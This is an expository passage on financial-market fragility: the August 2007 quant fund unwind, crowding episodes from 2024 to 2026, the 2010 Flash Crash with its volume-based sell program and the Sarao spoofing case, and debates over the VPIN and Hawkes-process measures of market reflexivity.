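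During the crash of 19 October 1987, portfolio insurance programmes sold mostly through share index futures, and so many followed similar rules that their orders helped push prices down. A test on earlier prices could not show this effect because it assumed there would always be a buyer. Economists disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash, because shares also fell steeply in countries where few investors used it.

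### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of America's most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds suffered record losses. Many held market-neutral portfolios, buying some shares and shorting an equal value of others, so that a move in the whole market should have little effect. A Highbridge fund was down 18 per cent for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Yet the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on both 7 and 8 August.

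The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy as a stand-in. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With $N$ shares, the weight of share $i$ is

$$\omega_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right),$$

where $R_{i,t-1}$ is the share's return on the previous day and $R_{m,t-1}$ is the average return of all the shares. This contrarian strategy earns money when prices reverse. It loses when they keep going the same way, as they would if somebody were selling a large portfolio over several days, so its losses can reveal a liquidation.

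The simulation ignores trading costs, but its returns over time show how the funds became vulnerable. The strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, as more money went into similar funds. To match its 1998 return, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 in 2007. Khandani and Lo therefore also calculated results at 8 to 1, with four dollars of shares bought and four sold short for each dollar of equity.

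| Date in 2007 | Contrarian strategy | At 8 to 1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | 0.50% | 2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | 5.92% | 23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The Monday figures are the weekly totals minus the other four days. The loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's daily volatility in 2006. A backtest on weekly data would have missed it because the loss over the full week was unremarkable. The leveraged total assumes the fund kept its positions all week. A fund that halved them after Wednesday's close would have ended the week down about 8 per cent.

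Testing on more history would not have helped, because the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default and the troubles of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management forced large sales of bonds. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because fewer firms then traded both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios, less money followed such share strategies, and the funds borrowed less.

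Their unwind hypothesis for 2007 starts with losses on mortgage-related investments. At least one large fund or trading desk, perhaps needing cash, quickly sold a market-neutral portfolio. Funds with similar holdings lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Prices rebounded on Friday, which supports this account because bad news about the companies would have changed prices for longer. The largest losses were also on shares of middle-sized companies, which such funds would favour because the largest companies offered little profit and the smallest were hard to trade in volume.

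Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, examined every trade in 1,500 companies' shares from July to September. They built portfolios on five well-known measures, including the ratio of a company's accounting value to its market price and the share's recent performance. They also simulated a crude market maker that, every five minutes, bought the shares that had just fallen most and shorted those that had just risen most.

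The results suggested two unwinds. One began at 10:45 on 1 August and ended by about 11:30. The other ran from the opening of trading on 6 August until about 13:00, with the heaviest losses among financial companies. The portfolios that seem to have been being sold differed between the two dates, so different funds may have been responsible.

The simulated market maker earned an average of 5.1 basis points per five-minute trade on 1 August. It lost 1.3 on 6 August, 1.1 on 7 August, 18.7 on 8 August and 9.8 on 9 August. Khandani and Lo suspect that hedge funds which had been acting as market makers stopped on 8 August. Unlike the exchanges' official market makers, these funds had no duty to keep trading. Their departure would explain why losses grew sharply even though most of the five measures showed no stronger signs of portfolio selling than earlier in the week. In the loop formula, halving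 the market depth $D$ doubles the loop factor, even if the funds' holdings and borrowing stay the same.

The timing is uncertain, however. The estimated effect of trades on prices had already risen in late July, and it next jumped on 10 August, after the worst losses. Prices had largely recovered by 13 August. Someone who set up the contrarian portfolio at the close on 8 August and held it for five trading days would have earned 8.2 per cent without extra borrowing, despite losing 4 per cent on the first day.

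Khandani and Lo inferred all of this from prices and volumes. They saw no fund's positions, trading records or loans, and they describe their conclusions as speculative. They can't say who sold first, or why. Several managers may have decided at the start of August to borrow less, without knowing how many others held the same shares. There is strong evidence of a crowded exit, but much weaker evidence that a single forced seller started it.

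### Selling ahead of a distressed fund

Other traders may deliberately make a forced sale worse. In a 2005 model by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, as summarised by Cont and Wagalath, other investors do best by shorting a distressed fund's holdings and buying them back once the fund has finished selling.

Suppose a fund must sell 400,000 shares at a starting price of 20 dollars, and every 100,000 shares sold lower the price by 10 cents. If no one else traded, the fund would get an average of 19.80. But a rival that knows about the sale shorts 100,000 shares before the fund sells, at an average of 19.95. The fund then sells at an average of 19.70, and the rival buys its shares back at about 19.55. The rival gains 40,000 dollars, and the fund receives 40,000 dollars less than it would have without the rival.

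A fund that notices a rival trading ahead of an ordinary order can stop and wait, but a forced seller may not have that choice. The rival's selling also means the fund has to sell more. In the example, it lowers the price by 10 cents, or 0.5 per cent, and a fund with leverage of 5 must then sell another 2 per cent of its positions. A trader who might have bought the fund's shares cheaply also has a reason to wait until the selling is over.

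Cont and Wagalath's *Running For The Exit* shows that short selling of a distressed fund's positions can raise the correlation between otherwise unrelated assets. Price data alone therefore can't distinguish such predatory selling from deleveraging by funds with similar holdings. The two studies of August 2007 don't establish whether predatory selling took place that month.

### Crowding episodes from 2024 to 2026

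China's quantitative funds went through a similar squeeze in February 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied*, the leading managers trailed the CSI 500 share index by an average of 12 percentage points in the two weeks to 8 February. They had added shares in smaller companies to portfolios that were supposed to track the index. When those shares slumped, some investors withdrew money and the funds sold shares.

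The fall then triggered losses on derivatives known as snowballs, and brokers responded by selling index futures. Market-neutral funds short these futures to protect themselves against a market-wide fall, and the brokers' selling made that protection more expensive. Some of the funds had leverage of up to 300 per cent. They closed their positions, which meant selling more shares in small companies.

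Government action caused some of the losses. State-led funds bought exchange-traded funds, which lifted the indexes, and regulators restricted share lending, which raised the prices of some shares that quantitative funds had shorted. In the final week the CSI 500 gained almost 13 per cent, but only 11 per cent of mainland shares did better than the index. A fund holding 2,000 shares would have fallen behind the index that week even if nobody had been forced to sell. The 12 points therefore include the effects of crowding, state buying and the new rules, which can't be separated using the published figures.

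The losses of October 2025 look more like those of August 2007. Finance News Network, citing a Goldman Sachs note, reported that systematic funds, which trade by algorithm, lost about 1.8 per cent in the first four trading days of the month while American share indexes reached record highs. The funds lost on both the shares they owned and the shares they had shorted, as one would expect if many of them were closing the same positions, but the report gave no data on their holdings. The loss was also small compared with the funds' remaining gain of about 11 per cent for the year.

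According to another Goldman note, reported in July 2026, systematic funds' gains for the year had shrunk from 14.4 per cent on 22 June to 10.8 per cent (CNA, 2026). The funds lost money mainly by betting against some of the most crowded parts of the market, including American shares. Such bets can lose money even when no similar funds are forced to sell. Sharp moves in chipmakers' shares, amplified by heavily indebted Korean retail investors, also contributed to the losses. The note's clearest evidence of deleveraging concerned human stock-pickers, who had left trades related to artificial intelligence so quickly that hedge funds' leverage fell to its lowest level in a year.

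Share prices would have fallen in the sell-off of October and November 2026 even if no two funds had held the same shares. Investors worried about the cost of borrowing for AI projects and the returns on them, and many reduced their risk before the American midterm elections. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 6.6 per cent in October. Prices rallied after the vote, then dropped sharply on 5 November. Funds that bet on and against technology shares lost more than 4 per cent that day, according to Goldman estimates in The Business Times' *Tech sell-off wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting layoffs and risk cuts* (2026).

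The economic and political news counts toward the initial fall $x_0$ in the loop, and crowding could have affected only the loop factor. Several large funds did cut leverage and dismiss teams that had lost money. Goldman described hedge funds selling shares they had just bought in large cloud-computing companies. The research firm PivotalPath found a high and growing overlap among the ten largest multi-strategy funds, but it was warning about the possible effects of an unwind. Unlike in August 2007, the whole market was falling, so losses at similar funds are weak evidence of forced selling.

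### Measuring crowding

A fund can at least estimate what its own exit would cost. *Risk management for whales* (Cont and Wagalath, 2015) applies the deleveraging model to JPMorgan's loss of 6.2 billion dollars in 2012, when the bank closed a huge position in credit derivatives. A standard estimate gave the bank a 5% chance of losing more than about 0.5 billion dollars over five months. Including the effect of the bank's own sales raised that threshold to about 10.5 billion. In the model, a loss as large as the bank's didn't require an extreme market move. Cont and Wagalath made the calculation afterwards, knowing the size of the position and how long the bank took to sell it.

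A crowd of funds with the same positions can move prices as much as one very large trader. To use the same method, a fund would need to know the total size of the crowd's positions, $A$, and how much the crowd has borrowed, but it knows only its own positions and borrowing.

One indirect measure of crowding uses everyday trading costs. *Co-impact*, the 2018 study by Bucci and co-authors described earlier, examined large orders by institutional investors in American shares and found that prices respond mainly to the net total of all the orders under way. Suppose ten funds each buy 0.1 per cent of a share's daily volume on the same day. If the share's volatility is 2 per cent, the square-root law predicts that one such order alone would move the price by about 6 basis points, and all ten together by about 20. A fund whose trading costs are far higher than its order size would predict may therefore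 be trading in the same direction as others. But this measure detects only trading on that day, so it can miss funds that bought the same shares months ago.

Khandani and Lo also calculated, for each day of 2007, how much of the variation in share turnover between companies came from their rankings on the five measures. The proportion never exceeded 5 per cent before July, then passed 10 per cent in early August. Anyone can do this calculation with public data, but the signal appeared only when the selling had apparently begun. *Fire sales forensics* uses unusual changes in volatility and correlation to estimate how much distressed funds sold, and its method also works only once they have started selling.

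Correlations between funds' returns can give an earlier warning, but they are hard to interpret. Khandani and Lo found that the correlation between the returns of multi-strategy funds and emerging-market funds rose from 7 per cent in 1994–2000 to 52 per cent in 2001–2007. The funds may have owned more of the same assets or depended on the same lenders, or they may simply have become more exposed to market-wide movements.

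A single fund can't tell from its own data how crowded its strategy is. It has only its own positions and trades and anonymous public data, which can look the same at very different levels of crowding until the funds reach their borrowing limits. In the example of the 100 funds, each fund's sale after a 2 per cent fall lowers the price by only 0.01 per cent. A fund that tested only its own impact would predict a total fall of about 2.01 per cent, but the real fall is close to 4 per cent.

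Even people who work in the market may not see how crowded a strategy is. In their first paper, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened in August 2007. A year later, they thought that even those directly involved may not have been fully aware of what was going on around them. Banks that lend to hedge funds see the positions of several clients, but not those of funds that borrow elsewhere. Khandani and Lo concluded that mapping the links between funds may be impossible unless regulators collect the data, because the industry protects its strategies as trade secrets.

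## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Regulators had records of which account made each futures trade during the Flash Crash, whereas Khandani and Lo had to infer the events of August 2007 from public prices. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate America's futures and share markets, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later studied the futures records in more detail in *The Flash Crash*. The regulators' staff traced the start of the steepest fall to one automated sale of futures, but how much of the crash that sale explains is still disputed.

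### The sequence of events

Shares had been weak all day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5 per cent and the VIX had risen by 22.5 per cent since the opening. The value of waiting buy orders in the E-mini, the most heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly 6 billion dollars early that morning to 2.65 billion, according to the staff report.

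One E-mini contract is worth 50 dollars times the index, which came to about 55,000 dollars that day. A seller gains if the index falls, so an investor who owns shares can sell futures as protection. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to do this with a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The staff did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed.

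| Eastern Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts begins |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent, and so does SPY, the largest exchange-traded fund on the same index |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1,056, and the exchange halts trading in it for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
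| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling as prices rise |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

In the first few minutes, three kinds of buyer took the fund's contracts: investors who wanted to hold them, arbitrageurs, and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and seldom hold a position for long. The high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, adding to the fund's selling.

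Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market. When the futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, they bought futures and sold SPY or the shares. For example, with the futures at 1,090 and the shares worth 1,092, the trade earns two points, or 100 dollars a contract. As a result, SPY fell about as much as the E-mini in the same four minutes.

By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the safeguard is meant to prevent a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, from moving the E-mini more than 6 points at once. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade. By the time the market reopened with an auction, more buyers had arrived.

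The market for individual shares got worse while the futures were recovering. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had set their programs to pause after unusually large price moves. When the programs paused, staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Some worried that their price data was wrong, and others that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms quoted worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market. Brokers who usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead, where there were few buyers.

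Some sell orders then met only stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers set far from the market price to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares traded for as little as one cent and others for as much as 100,000 dollars. Between 2:40 and 3:00, 2 billion shares traded, more than 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price.

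The exchanges cancelled all of those trades that evening. A backtest that uses the raw record could therefore buy a share at one cent, sell it for 40 dollars ten minutes later, and show a profit that no live account kept. The cut-off also created a risk that is easy to miss in a simulation. Suppose a share was worth 40 dollars at 2:40, and a firm bought it at 15 and sold it at 25. The exchanges would cancel the purchase, which was 62.5 per cent below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 37.5 per cent below. The firm would end the day short one share, which was worth almost 40 dollars again. Market makers told the regulators' staff that they held back partly because such cancellations were possible.

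### A selling rule tied to volume

The fund's broker offered several ways to carry out a large sale, and the trader picked the program from a pull-down menu, according to the trade magazine Financial Planning. The program's sales target each minute was 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

The rule slows the program's selling on a quiet day, which is sensible because a market that trades more can usually absorb more. It fails when volume rises without an increase in the number of people willing to hold the contracts. Suppose an investor sells 1,000 contracts to a fast trader, who sells them to another, and so on until they have changed hands ten times. The recorded volume is 10,000 contracts, but investors have sold only 1,000 and bought none. Under the rule, the program then sells another 900,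 which is 9% of that volume.

In an invented example, if total volume rises from 50,000 contracts a minute to 150,000, the program's sales at 9 per cent of volume rise from 4,500 a minute to 13,500. Something like this happened on 6 May. In the 14 seconds before the low, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect. Under the 9 per cent rule, the program could sell about 2,400 contracts in response to those trades, twelve times as many as the traders had added to their holdings.

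The program's own sales are part of the volume it responds to. Let $V_t$ be the market's volume in minute $t$, and $U$ the volume that would have occurred without the program. If every contract that the program sells leads to $m$ contracts of trading in all, counting the sale itself and any later trades it sets off,

$$V_t = U + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}.$$

As long as $0.09\,m$ is less than 1, volume settles at $U/(1-0.09\,m)$. With $U$ at 50,000 contracts a minute:

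| Contracts traded per contract sold ($m$) | Loop factor ($0.09\,m$) | Volume per minute once settled | Program's sales per minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 54,900 | 4,900 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 68,500 | 6,200 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 108,700 | 9,800 | 8 |

If $m$ goes above 11, volume never settles and the program keeps accelerating until it has nothing left to sell. Deleveraging creates the same kind of loop, but there losses drive it instead of volume. The real $m$ would have varied from minute to minute, and fast traders had other reasons to trade, so the model only shows how a rule that looks passive can speed up its own selling.

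The fund's experience gave it a misleading idea of the risk. In the previous twelve months it had made one other sale at least as large, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours. On 6 May, the fund sold the same number in about 20 minutes using the volume rule.

A test of the volume rule on recent data wouldn't have shown this either. On the three days before the crash, the E-mini traded about 2.4 million contracts a day over 405 minutes, or 5,900 a minute. At nine per cent of that, a steady 530 a minute, the sale would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes. A replay of those days would also have held volume fixed while the program sold. Adding 6 May to the record would not solve the problem, because the recorded volume already includes the program's sales and other traders'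 responses to them. That volume would stay the same in the simulation even if the tester replaced the rule with a gentler one.

### What the trading records showed

Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's records, which identify the accounts on both sides of every trade, to sort the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini between 3 and 6 May. They first looked for intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day but hold little. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its position at the end of the day could not exceed 5 per cent of its trading volume, on average, and its position during the day could typically differ from its end-of-day position by no more than 0.5 per cent of volume.

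The study classified the 16 intermediaries with the most trades as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. It used only the days before the crash to do this, so it didn't assume anything about how these accounts would behave on 6 May. It assigned accounts to the other categories day by day. Fundamental buyers and sellers traded at least 10 contracts and ended the day with a net position of at least 15 per cent of their volume. Small traders traded fewer than 10 contracts, and everyone else counted as opportunistic, a group that probably included many arbitrageurs.

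| Category | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3 to 5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Sixteen accounts took part in about a third of all trading on ordinary days, but their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. As prices fell on 6 May, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The intermediaries could not have absorbed that much without holding several times their usual limit. Opportunistic traders bought most of the excess, probably because many of them could sell shares against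 the futures they bought.

Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. On the three ordinary days, when the price rose by one tick (a quarter of an index point), high-frequency traders bought about 32 contracts in the same second and 17 more in the next, while market makers sold about 14. The difference matters because selling as the price falls speeds up the fall, while buying slows it.

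During the crash, the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change by a statistically significant amount, but the market makers' did. When the price fell by a tick, market makers normally bought about 15 contracts in the same second. While the market was falling, they bought only about one, and a second later they sold about 11.

The evidence that high-frequency traders behaved as usual during the crash is limited. The fall lasted 808 seconds, a small sample for detecting a change, and the model explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in their holdings on ordinary days. The records also contain only completed trades, so they would miss a change in the orders that programs placed and cancelled. But the result fits a simple explanation, that the fast programs behaved on 6 May as they always did and the outcome differed because the market had a large seller and few buyers.

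Fast programs can cost other traders money even when they behave as usual. Before the price rises by a tick, someone has to buy the last contracts on offer at the old price. On the ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for 57.7 per cent of the buying that took the last 100 contracts, compared with 34.0 per cent of all buying that took existing offers. They made only 14.8 per cent of the first 100 purchases at the new price. This is what one would expect if fast traders buy from slower traders who have not had time to withdraw their offers. The pattern was weaker on 6 May, when high-frequency traders accounted for 38.9 per cent of the buying that took the last 100 contracts and 27.0 per cent of such buying overall.

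In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it "by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". In the abstract of the final version, they reported only that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change.

### Disagreement over the large seller

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the emphasis on one customer. It called the sale a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the E-mini's volume that day. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

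These figures are consistent with the account of a rule that sped up. The program sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current trading fell whenever volume was growing. If volume jumped from 50,000 contracts in one minute to 150,000 in the next, the program would sell 4,500 in the second minute, or 3 per cent of that minute's volume. Its sales after the low also fit the rule. From 2:32 to the low at 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,600 a minute. It then sold the remaining 40,000 in five and a half minutes, or about 7,300 a minute, when prices had only just begun to recover.

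CME Group's stronger argument is that the fund made only a small share of the sales before the low, so others did most of the selling. According to the staff report, fundamental sellers sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, sellers would have sold about 45,000, slightly fewer than buyers bought. But that calculation assumes that everyone else would have traded the same amounts, and some people bought or sold only because the price had dropped. The records don't show how the afternoon would have gone without the fund.

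The square-root law gives another way to judge the sale. With a daily volatility of 2 per cent and a normal volume of 2.4 million contracts, it predicts that an order for 75,000 should move the price by

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{\frac{75{,}000}{2{,}400{,}000}} \approx 0.35\%.$$

The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, before the sell program was half finished. The market-impact law describes averages over many orders, and volatility on 6 May was much higher than usual. Even so, a trading cost estimate based on ordinary days would have been too low by a factor of more than ten, and the size of the order alone can't explain the gap.

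Large sales have come before other sudden falls. Kyle and Obizhaeva list the sales by portfolio insurers in the crash of October 1987; a 20 per cent drop in share futures at the opening three days later, after which the press identified the seller as George Soros; and the French bank Société Générale's quiet sale of a rogue trader's positions in January 2008. Such lists are prone to selection bias, because investigators look for a large seller after a crash but seldom when the market is calm.

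Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit" and, in *Crash Cart* (2010), also blamed bad news from Europe and the links between markets. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* reports that many fund managers, brokers and exchange officials at a conference that autumn doubted that a single order was responsible. They blamed, among other things, the fund's choice of program, market makers who withdrew, and small investors' stop-loss orders.

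### Buyers in other markets

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) focuses on the links between markets rather than on the seller. Many investors who would buy the S&P 500 at a lower price don't watch the E-mini, but trade SPY or individual shares on one of a dozen exchanges. A seller of futures reaches them only through arbitrageurs, who buy the futures and sell the shares. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can sell only to buyers already in the futures market (Menkveld, 2017).

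Suppose that for each 1 per cent fall in price, buyers of the E-mini take 10,000 contracts and buyers in other markets take the equivalent of 20,000. A sale of 30,000 contracts lowers the price by 1 per cent if arbitrageurs connect the markets and by 3 per cent if they don't. Someone who measured the E-mini's depth on normal days would have found 30,000 contracts for each 1 per cent, without knowing that two-thirds of them depended on other firms' arbitrage programs.

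Menkveld and Yueshen found that prices for the same asset began to differ between markets just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, estimates that the large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at poor prices. This was about 2.4 to 5.6 per cent of the value of the sale, or 7 to 16 times what the square-root law would predict. When the gap was widest, the seller could sell futures only at prices over 1 per cent below that of SPY.

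The staff's interviews seem to contradict this, because arbitrage firms said they were buying the E-mini and selling SPY or shares as prices fell. But arbitrage can weaken without stopping, and the widest gap between E-mini and SPY prices came during the recovery, when the E-mini rose more slowly. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The crash might also have caused the gap, if arbitrageurs pulled back because prices had become too volatile.

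WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* reports that some researchers found growing delays in published SPY prices, starting at about the time of the crash. If SPY falls by 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds and its published price is five seconds old, SPY will look almost 0.6 per cent higher than it is, and a gap will appear even if none exists. In the recovery, the same delay would make SPY look too cheap, so it can't explain why SPY was then the more expensive of the two. A delay could therefore exaggerate the early warning signs but not the later losses.

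### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader who worked from his parents' home in west London. American prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. His program placed large sell orders in the E-mini a few ticks above the best price and moved them whenever the price moved, so buyers almost never reached them.

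Spoof orders, which their owners don't intend to fill, can lower the price without trading. Many programs use the order book to predict the next price move. If the book shows 3,000 contracts for sale near the current price and 3,000 wanted, such a program expects little change. If a spoofer then offers another 3,000, the contracts for sale outnumber those wanted by two to one, and the program may sell or lower its own offers. The spoofer buys at the reduced price and cancels the fake orders. A backtest cannot correct for this, because recorded order books don't mark which orders their owners meant to fill. A strategy that learns from the book may therefore learn to respond to spoofing, and lose money once the spoofer leaves or changes method.

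According to the authorities, Sarao ran his program for more than two hours on 6 May, with orders worth up to about 200 million dollars, and switched it off at about 2:40 p.m. The steep fall began a minute later. His orders could have contributed by making buyers more cautious beforehand, but they were no longer in the order book when the price fell fastest. At 2:30, buyers were still bidding for 2.65 billion dollars' worth of E-mini contracts, more than 13 times the value of his orders.

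After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) offered to review any new information but repeated its conclusion, reached with regulators, that the futures market had not caused the crash. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2010 staff report, which traces the start of the crash to the E-mini. The researchers covered by WatersTechnology thought the charges were probably overblown. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. His plea established that he had manipulated the market over several years, but it did not require proof that he had caused the Flash Crash.

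### Order flow as a warning

A measure that gave warning of such a crash would help both traders and exchanges. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, claimed that theirs did. The measure, known as VPIN, tries to detect "toxic" order flow, in which market makers keep trading with people who know more than they do. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time, estimates how much of each bucket consists of buying and how much of selling, and averages the imbalance over the last $k$ buckets:

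$$\mathrm{VPIN} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{|V_j^{B}-V_j^{S}|}{V_j^{B}+V_j^{S}}.$$

A bucket with 35,000 contracts bought and 15,000 sold contributes 0.4. Easley and colleagues found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash.

Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so the method has to classify each trade by which side initiated it. Easley and colleagues estimated this from the price change over short intervals. If the price rises sharply, the formula uses the normal distribution function $\Phi$ to count most of the interval's volume as buying. If the price falls by two standard deviations, the formula counts $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3 per cent, as buying and the rest as selling, an imbalance of 0.95. The result would be the same even if high-frequency traders had passed the same contracts back and forth.

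Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN reached its record high after the crash, not before it, and predicted short-term volatility poorly. Easley and colleagues published a rejoinder defending the measure. In *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity and Early Warning Signals for Market Turbulence* (2015), Andersen and Bondarenko checked VPIN's price-based method of classifying trades against exchange data that show who started each trade. When they classified trades accurately, VPIN behaved in the opposite way to the original measure. The original did not help predict volatility once they controlled for current volume and volatility.

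### Estimating how much activity is provoked by earlier activity

Both the volume rule and the fast traders responded to other people's trades. One can try to measure how common such responses are across the whole market with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. The expected number of events per second at time $t$ is

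$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t}\phi(t-t_i).$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news, and the sum runs over all past events $t_i$. The kernel $\phi$ describes how strongly an event raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The area under the kernel is the branching ratio $n$, the average number of further events that one event directly provokes.

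With a branching ratio of 0.8, one outside event provokes 0.8 others on average, which provoke 0.64, and so on:

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5.$$

With a branching ratio $n$ of 0.8, there are five events in total for each outside event, and four of them are responses. The branching ratio is therefore also the share of events triggered by earlier events. It plays the same role as the loop factor in deleveraging, and the average rate of events, $\mu/(1-n)$, is no longer finite once $n$ reaches 1.

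To estimate $n$, researchers choose a formula for the kernel, usually with a few adjustable parameters, and find the parameter values that make the recorded event times most probable. One common choice is $\phi(t) = \alpha e^{-\beta t}$, for which $n = \alpha/\beta$. If $\mu$ is 0.2 events per second, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.5, then $n$ is 0.8 and the market averages one event per second.

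Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, estimated the E-mini's branching ratio, the share of changes in its mid price triggered by earlier changes rather than by outside events. The ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to above 0.7 from 2007 to 2010, over a period in which computers took over much of the trading. By this estimate, each outside event led on average to about 1.4 price changes in total in 1998 and more than 3.3 from 2007. During the Flash Crash, the estimated ratio rose close to 1. It showed no such rise on 27 April 2010, when prices also fell sharply but in response to the downgrading of Greek debt.

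Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, used the same contract and reached a different conclusion. They found that the kernel fades much more slowly than an exponential, with some influence lasting for days. Filimonov and Sornette had fitted the model to windows of minutes, and in a short window, a price change provoked by something hours earlier looks as if it had an outside cause. With the slower kernel, the branching ratio was close to 1 in every year from 1998 to 2011. Computers made the responses faster, not more common. On this view, a ratio near 1 can't warn of a crash, because the ratio is always near 1.

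Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) then offered a check that doesn't require choosing a kernel. It needs only the mean and variance of the number of events in long windows:

$$n \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}.$$

If events are independent, the variance equals the mean and $n$ is zero. With a mean of 100 events and a variance of 2,500, $n$ is 0.8. This method also gave values of $n$ near 1 for S&P 500 futures.

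Filimonov and Sornette (2015) replied, in *Apparent Criticality and Calibration Issues in the Hawkes Self-Excited Point Process Model*, that long samples mix quiet periods with busy ones, and that the mixture can look like self-excitation. The check above makes their point easy to see. Suppose that events are completely independent, but half of the windows have an average of 50 and the other half 150. The overall mean is 100. The variance is 100 from chance plus $50^2 = 2{,}500$ from the difference between the two kinds of window, or 2,600. The formula then gives

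$$n \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{100}{2{,}600}} = 0.80,$$

although no event provoked any other. They also showed that imprecise time stamps distort the estimates, and they stood by their earlier results.

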